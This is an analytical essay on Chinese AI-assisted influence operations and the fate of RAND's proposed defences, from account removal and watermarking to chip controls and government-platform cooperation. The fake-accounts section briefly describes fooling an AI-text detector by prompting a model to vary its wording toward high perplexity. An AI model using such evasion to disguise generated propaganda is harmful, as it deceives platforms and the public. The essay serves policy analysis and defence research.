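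OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to measure Chinese operations. That is right for the harassment of dissidents. One user described provoking a critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filing thousands of complaints about his replies, and creating dozens of lookalike accounts. On 29 November 2025, X was restricting Hui's account and a search for his name returned impostors. The investigators couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. The user also suggested that operators had supported their false complaints with AI-generated screenshots at least once.

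Linvill also considers Spamouflage better at silencing people than at persuading them. But silencing one man differs from faking a majority, and most of these tactics depend more on staff and persistence than on AI. DiResta's rule in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact" applies to both aims.

### Contractors

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more cases. The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans on X and posted comments and comic strips about data centres driving up electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions across several platforms.

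One of their planning documents called for "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" on Facebook that would post lifestyle content and interact with each other so that the engagement looked natural. This is very close to what Marcellino and colleagues had predicted. The posts OpenAI found on X were cruder, with images about ordinary people subsidising AI and hashtags that few people would search for, such as #capacityauction.

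The second group wrote like members of China's public security system and called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. They asked for batches of short, colloquial comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six categories on a scale of how far an operation spreads.

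OpenAI has an interest in how these campaigns are seen. It needs data centres, and accounts linked to the second group had been spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The company would benefit if people associated criticism of AI with Beijing. Its finding that hardly anyone noticed either campaign goes against that interest, which makes the finding easier to believe.

### GoLaxy

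The most ambitious known design belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers revealed a cache of the company's internal documents, which *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson) later made public. Defense One (2025) noted that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed, though the researchers saw signs that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies.

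*Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) details the findings of Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that analysed the 399 pages. GoLaxy's "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System" monitors political news and opinion, selects people to target, writes text in different styles for different audiences, and publishes it through hundreds of humanlike bot accounts that operators control from one dashboard. Li Bicheng had outlined much the same system in 2019, except for the selection of individual targets.

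Some of the pages record work GoLaxy had done, including a weekly report that tracked 634,448 items of online content shortly before Taiwan's January 2024 election. The company also held 170 files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. All of this is surveillance rather than propaganda, though it could be used to guide propaganda.

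The Chinese activities closest to RAND's forecast are plans. GoLaxy proposed at least 100 virtual personas that would communicate in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English across ten scripted scenarios, using text, photographs, audio and video. It apparently wrote the proposal for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies tend to overstate their products in pitches. Even so, GoLaxy admitted that building convincing accounts in bulk without being caught remained a bottleneck, much as Marcellino and colleagues had suspected it might.

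There is much less evidence of actual use. Doublethink Lab identified four accounts that it confidently attributes to GoLaxy, in part because company engineers had followed or befriended two of them. That is far fewer than hundreds, and it doesn't show how many people the system reached. Vanderbilt University (2025) wrote only that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

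GoLaxy denied in a written statement that it had provided technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Goldstein and Benson included the statement in an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). Before the release, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said its reporters had been unable to verify the documents.

Even the best-known detail, the files on American politicians, is uncertain. Goldstein and Benson counted profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, and The Record specified 117 Republicans, but The Online Citizen described a template covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The repeated number suggests that someone confused the number of the Congress with a count of its members. Goldstein and Benson thought the company might be preparing to expand to the United States, but its active deployments appeared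 confined to the Indo-Pacific.

The most important page on the PLA's role lists the clients of a company that sells AI propaganda. They include PLA Unit 61716, better known as Base 311, along with China's internet regulator, a science and technology body under the Central Military Commission, and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office. The list is the first strong sign of a commercial link between the PLA's known influence unit and such a company. But the company also sells monitoring, and the list doesn't show which product the unit bought or whether the unit used it.

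### Beijing's denials

After Graphika's 2026 findings, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said that China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections", according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). This denial is hard to reconcile with the public evidence, although that evidence does not show who gave the orders.

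Beauchamp-Mustafaga also found that PLA researchers widely believed the US government was developing AI to undermine the Chinese Communist Party, or was already using it against China. One article in July 2023 described an American "influence machine" that would combine machine-written content with personal targeting. The US Defense Department says Beijing regards its own operations as defensive because it counts foreign criticism of the Party as an attack.

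The belief has some basis. PLA writers often recount public reports of American influence operations, and in September 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had opened a sweeping review of its clandestine psychological operations. American activity helps explain why PLA researchers keep asking for these tools, though it doesn't make the Chinese denials any truer. It also makes the researchers' writings harder to interpret, since an article about what AI could do to China may be a warning, a proposal or both.

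### What investigators can't see

Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* on 29 October 2026 that public reporting had found no visible Chinese activity aimed at the midterms. Graphika published its three sets of accounts the next day. Cook had warned that her conclusion might not hold because researchers had barely looked at two obvious channels: WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese-speaking Americans use, and the Chinese AI models that American developers now build on. Government officials see more but share little of it. Drozdiak (2026) quoted anonymous sources in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* who said that Russia had been the most aggressive and that China was also active.

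AI companies see even less, because each can see only what people do with its own models. OpenAI noticed the police user in its February case because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. The propaganda that investigators found online did not appear to come from ChatGPT, and OpenAI cannot monitor a team that runs DeepSeek or Qwen on its own machines.

Investigators catch operators through recycled accounts, odd punctuation and repeated hashtags, so the known cases are probably clumsier than average. Every count above would miss an operator who avoided all of these. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that trained software to find covert accounts, provides some evidence that such operators exist. Its *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russia and China are using accounts that behave more like humans instead of flooding platforms with easy content. If that is right, the RAND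 paper's description of believable messengers was a better guide than the op-ed's description of a flood. Still, the failure to find a large hidden success does not show that there is one.

### Adoption, output, engagement and the PLA

Chinese police-linked teams, government contractors and Spamouflage have all used generative AI for text, images, video, translation or office work. The op-ed's safest prediction was that Chinese operators would adopt the technology. Most of them seem to use it to assist human staff, and there is no public case of an autonomous network of the kind Li designed.

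It is unclear whether total output has grown. Google considers Spamouflage, which it calls Dragonbridge, the most prolific pro-Beijing operator it monitors, and cited its "massive scale" in a statement carried by Fine Day Radio in early 2026. But in 2023 Nimmo had already called it the largest known operation of its kind. To show a large increase, researchers would need to count the same kinds of posts in the same places before and after the operators adopted AI, but the published cases cover different networks, each at a single point in time.

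Engagement has mostly been negligible. Operations that tried to sway foreign voters or the wider public typically drew an audience made up largely of the operators' own accounts. Shadow Play and the TikTok video are exceptions, and the harassment of dissidents does harm that view counts don't measure.

The PLA's responsibility remains unproven. The cases with the best attribution have been traced to the police, the Ministry of State Security or private companies. Base 311 is on GoLaxy's client list, which makes PLA adoption more likely than it looked in February 2024. The obvious next step is to look for a contract or an account traceable to the unit, since either would settle the question and its researchers' articles can't.

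## The proposed defences and what became of them

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino based their recommendations in the TIME op-ed on the premise that rules were unlikely ever to cover generative AI everywhere. A defence that works only if the attacker's AI follows American rules is therefore little use. As Marcellino and colleagues pointed out in the RAND paper, safety limits on ChatGPT can't stop Russia from using YaLM 100B, an open-source Russian language model, or the PLA from using PanGu-Alpha, a Chinese one. The premise has held up well. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi in 2025, the operators went ahead without it.

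The op-ed makes three recommendations. The RAND paper covers much more but is less firm, presenting its proposals as options for discussion, none of them "easy choices".

### Fake accounts

Both texts recommend that platforms remove more inauthentic accounts and make new ones harder to open. The RAND team reached this position partly because the obvious alternative, software that recognises AI-written text, worked poorly in 2023. Many detectors measured perplexity, which is roughly how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text, so a low score suggested that a machine had written the text. But a user could fool OpenAI's detector by telling ChatGPT to vary its words and aim for a perplexity of about 600. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Marcellino and colleagues also suggested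 teaching military personnel to look for flaws in AI images, such as extra fingers, but better image models soon made this advice obsolete.

Investigators can learn more from an account than from the text it posts. An account has a creation date, a login history and perhaps a pattern of acting together with other accounts, and better writing hides none of these. When a platform removes an account, the operator also loses its followers.

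The main objection to stricter sign-up is that fake accounts are cheap. In December 2025, University of Cambridge researchers reported in *Science* that getting a fake account past phone verification cost about 26 cents on average with an American number and almost five dollars with a Japanese one. At those prices, a thousand personas would cost about $260 or a little under $5,000. Both sums are trivial for a government, though the higher one would add up if platforms kept deleting the accounts within days. Stricter sign-up also does nothing about old accounts that change hands, as Coolture apparently did.

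Platforms still remove fake accounts, including accounts used in the Takaichi campaign. But Rapid City Post's *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* reported experts' concern that platforms had cut back on content moderation. In November 2025 X began showing the country where an account is based, which exposes only operators who fail to disguise their location.

Disclosure is largely voluntary. In July 2026, the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* urged social media and AI companies to report regularly on the operations they find, as OpenAI and Meta had done. Marcellino and colleagues had gone further in the RAND paper, suggesting laws requiring transparency and access for researchers. The European Union has such a law, the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission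 used it to fine X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for selling "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who bought them.

Identity checks appear only in the RAND paper. If platforms had to verify users as banks do, an operator would need a real or stolen identity for every persona, which would make it harder to run personas in large numbers. But the checks would also limit anonymous speech. Marcellino and colleagues warned that people with unpopular opinions, such as critics of a government, rely on anonymity. These people include Chinese exiles with relatives in China, who are among Spamouflage's targets. The checks would apply only to platforms based in the United States.

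South Korea tried something similar. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments, and in 2012 its Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. The court found no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. American law has no general requirement of this kind.

### Provenance and watermarks

In the RAND paper, Marcellino and colleagues suggested watermarks for AI output and a public chain of custody for authentic media. They imagined keeping the chain of custody on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can change without others noticing. The op-ed mentions neither the watermarks nor the chain of custody.

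The industry has since settled on a simpler design called C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and how it has changed. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's public certificate. If somebody has altered the file without adding a new signed entry, the recomputed hash won't match the signed one.

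A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and whether the file has changed since it was signed. It can't show that the scene wasn't staged. It is also easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't carry it and many platforms strip it out. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

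A text watermark slightly raises the chance that a model will choose certain words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each word is generated, and the model favours the green ones. A detector with the key counts the green words. If the split is even, about half the words in human writing should be green. A 200-word text would have at least 140 green words by chance less than once in 100 million tries, so a text with that many is almost certainly machine-written. But social media posts are much shorter. A 20-word post would have the same proportion, at least 14 green words, by chance about 6 percent of the time, so a platform using this threshold would wrongly flag almost 58,000 of every million human posts of that length.

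Even a perfect watermark would miss the personas that worried RAND, because an operator can run an open model that doesn't add one. Signing photographs doesn't help with a text comment under a news story. Platforms can't treat an unmarked comment as suspicious, because human comments have no watermark either. Signed media could also help the deception, since a persona looks more real when it posts a genuine, verifiable photo of a dog.

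The laws in this area have the same gap, because a covert operator would ignore them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market until February 2027 to begin marking.

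China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and are stricter in some ways. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files and add a visible one where the content might confuse the public. Platforms must check for the hidden label. A provider may omit the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but must then keep a log for at least six months. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do little about a police team that runs DeepSeek on its own computers and posts on X.

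### Chip controls

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino asked the government to consider using a forthcoming revision of its export controls to cover more of the hardware that trains large language models. They reasoned that models get much harder to regulate once they exist. Anyone can copy a model file, whereas advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make.

The Commerce Department revised its chip export rules on 17 October 2023, twelve days after the op-ed. The revision did roughly what Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino wanted, though the department had been planning it before they wrote. The 2022 rules had covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia had responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The new rule covered both chips because it dropped the test for data exchange speed.

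American policy has gone back and forth since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control advanced chips almost worldwide, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April and allowed it again that summer. In December President Trump said he would permit sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese labs had also been using chips abroad that they couldn't import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

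Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino propose restricting the hardware for training new models, which fits badly with the op-ed's own evidence. CounterCloud's developer used off-the-shelf tools and didn't need that hardware.

The RAND paper is more candid about the limits of these defences. Marcellino and colleagues noted that GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to develop, which would deter some small groups but not a military with an estimated budget of more than $290 billion. The image generator Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train and runs on a personal computer, and they thought hardware bans were unlikely to affect the spread of such image models. They also doubted that the United States could keep the technology from every hostile state, Iran for example.

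DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that the 2023 revision of the export controls banned. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino were therefore right that the earlier controls had a gap. But chip controls cannot withdraw a model that has already been released. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and police-linked operators have since experimented with it.

Controls may still delay better models. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas chips entirely. Such a delay could hold back agents that plan and coordinate whole campaigns. It would do much less to limit written propaganda, since GPT-3's was already almost as persuasive in 2020 as the originals written by people.

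### Government and platforms

Cooperation between government and platforms has fared worst of the op-ed's three recommendations. The RAND paper also called for a joint response by government and industry. Critics object that officials who report posts to a platform may end up censoring Americans.

A lawsuit was already challenging the government's contacts with platforms when the op-ed appeared, though Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino don't mention it. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had sued the Biden administration, alleging that it had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty barred many officials from some kinds of contact with platforms, and an appeals court then narrowed the order.

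In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out what remained, in *Murthy v. Missouri*. *Supreme Court Rules in Jawboning Case* (Gluck, 2024) reported that six of the nine justices found that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a "concrete link" between their injuries and the officials' conduct. The court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. EPIC's *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concluded that officials were free to share information with platforms about misinformation campaigns that threatened elections.

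The Trump administration deliberately took the opposite approach. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of censoring Americans "under the guise of combatting" misinformation. White House spokesman Kush Desai later told The Daily Signal that the pressure on platforms was among the Biden administration's "most egregious acts of corruption". In *murthy v. missouri*, Masnick argues that the contacts with platforms were reasonable and not coercive, and that Doughty's ruling relied on invented quotations and others taken out of context.

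In March 2026 the two sides settled. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana lasts ten years and bars the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two public health authorities from threatening five platforms to make them suppress protected speech. Judge Doughty approved it, according to Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. The decree is much narrower than the rhetoric around it suggests. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and it explicitly lets officials give platforms information that "the companies are free to use as they wish", so a CISA official could still tell Meta that the PLA was running an account.

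The worry about free speech is reasonable given the threat RAND described, because the better fake personas imitate ordinary Americans, the more likely officials are to report a real American by mistake. That risk is a stronger reason to require careful evidence and public rules than to close the offices that gather the evidence.

According to the Brennan Center, early in Trump's second term the FBI shut down its foreign influence task force, which had shared information with states and platforms. CISA lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections. The State Department closed the Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda. Congress was partly responsible for that closure, because it had let the center's mandate lapse in December 2024, before Trump returned to office.

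The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' hub for this work, lasted until August 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, accused it of politicising intelligence and moved its remaining functions elsewhere. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* replied that the center had never recommended censoring anyone and had publicised Iran's efforts to undermine Trump's candidacy. Its warnings helped both parties debunk a Russian video that purported to show mail-in ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. In the 2023 paper, the RAND team had wanted the government to discuss standards for publicly attributing such operations. The center's regular notices during the 2024 campaign were a step towards that.

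The administration partly reversed course in 2026. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reported that Gabbard had named two officials to lead the intelligence agencies' work on election threats, and that they had promised to keep the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked how any warning would reach local election officials now that CISA had shrunk. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that foreign powers could swing a presidential election but thought they could have "significant influence" on smaller races.

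In a memo on 28 September, five weeks before the midterms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence units to give priority to foreign interference. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) described the memo as routine. The Pentagon's statement, which Newsroom America reprinted in *Hegseth Signs Directive to Defend 2026 Elections From Foreign Threats* (2026), mentions exposing "foreign malign influence" but mostly concerns voting systems, which astroturfing doesn't affect.

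This didn't restore the help that others had lost. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, reported in mid-October that states and industry were getting less help from the federal government before the midterms. Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, to scrutinise the earlier cuts aggressively. Money alone wouldn't quickly bring back the lost expertise. Mike Moser, an election security specialist who resigned after CISA froze its election work, told CNN (2026) that the loss of CISA's partnerships was "a tragedy".

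### The Pentagon's own use of generative AI

The RAND paper also raised diplomatic options that the op-ed left out. The United States could hold unofficial talks with Chinese researchers, work on countermeasures with Taiwan and other allies, and watch for Chinese models trained on Taiwanese text. It could explore arms control for manipulation tools or, at a minimum, declare principles for its own use of them. Marcellino and colleagues doubted that a declaration would reassure Beijing, because neither side trusted the other.

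Two years later, in July 2025, RAND published *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, which advises the Pentagon on how to acquire these tools. Marcellino is the first of its five authors, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga is not among them. In the summary, the team finds that the Pentagon needs generative AI for influence activities but lacks investment and a department-wide plan. They expect it to help analyse large amounts of data, plan operations, draft and test messages, and measure results. They also mention Ghost Machine, an Army tool for deceiving enemy soldiers by mimicking people.

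The Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* says that the researchers interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from the Pentagon's influence organisations. That is a sensible way to learn what users need, but many of the people they consulted work on influence activities for a living, so it is a poor way to find out whether the United States should be doing more of them.

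The report could also help Beijing justify its own operations. PLA researchers already believed that the United States was building an AI "influence machine", and they can now cite a co-author of the op-ed. The summary describes Russian and Chinese campaigns that use generative AI to spread disinformation and disrupt elections, then calls the technology critical partly for the ability "to mount such campaigns where appropriate". "Such campaigns" may only mean influence campaigns in general, but a PLA writer has no reason to choose that more charitable reading.

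The report can't have caused China's interest, since Li Bicheng published his design six years earlier. The greater harm may be in third countries, which will find American complaints about covert personas less convincing if the Pentagon is buying similar tools. The Sociable highlighted a domestic risk, citing the RAND team's warning that it is getting harder to keep influence activities from affecting Americans as online audiences spread across borders. The team recommends guidelines for using AI-generated output, but leaves the Pentagon to decide what they should forbid.
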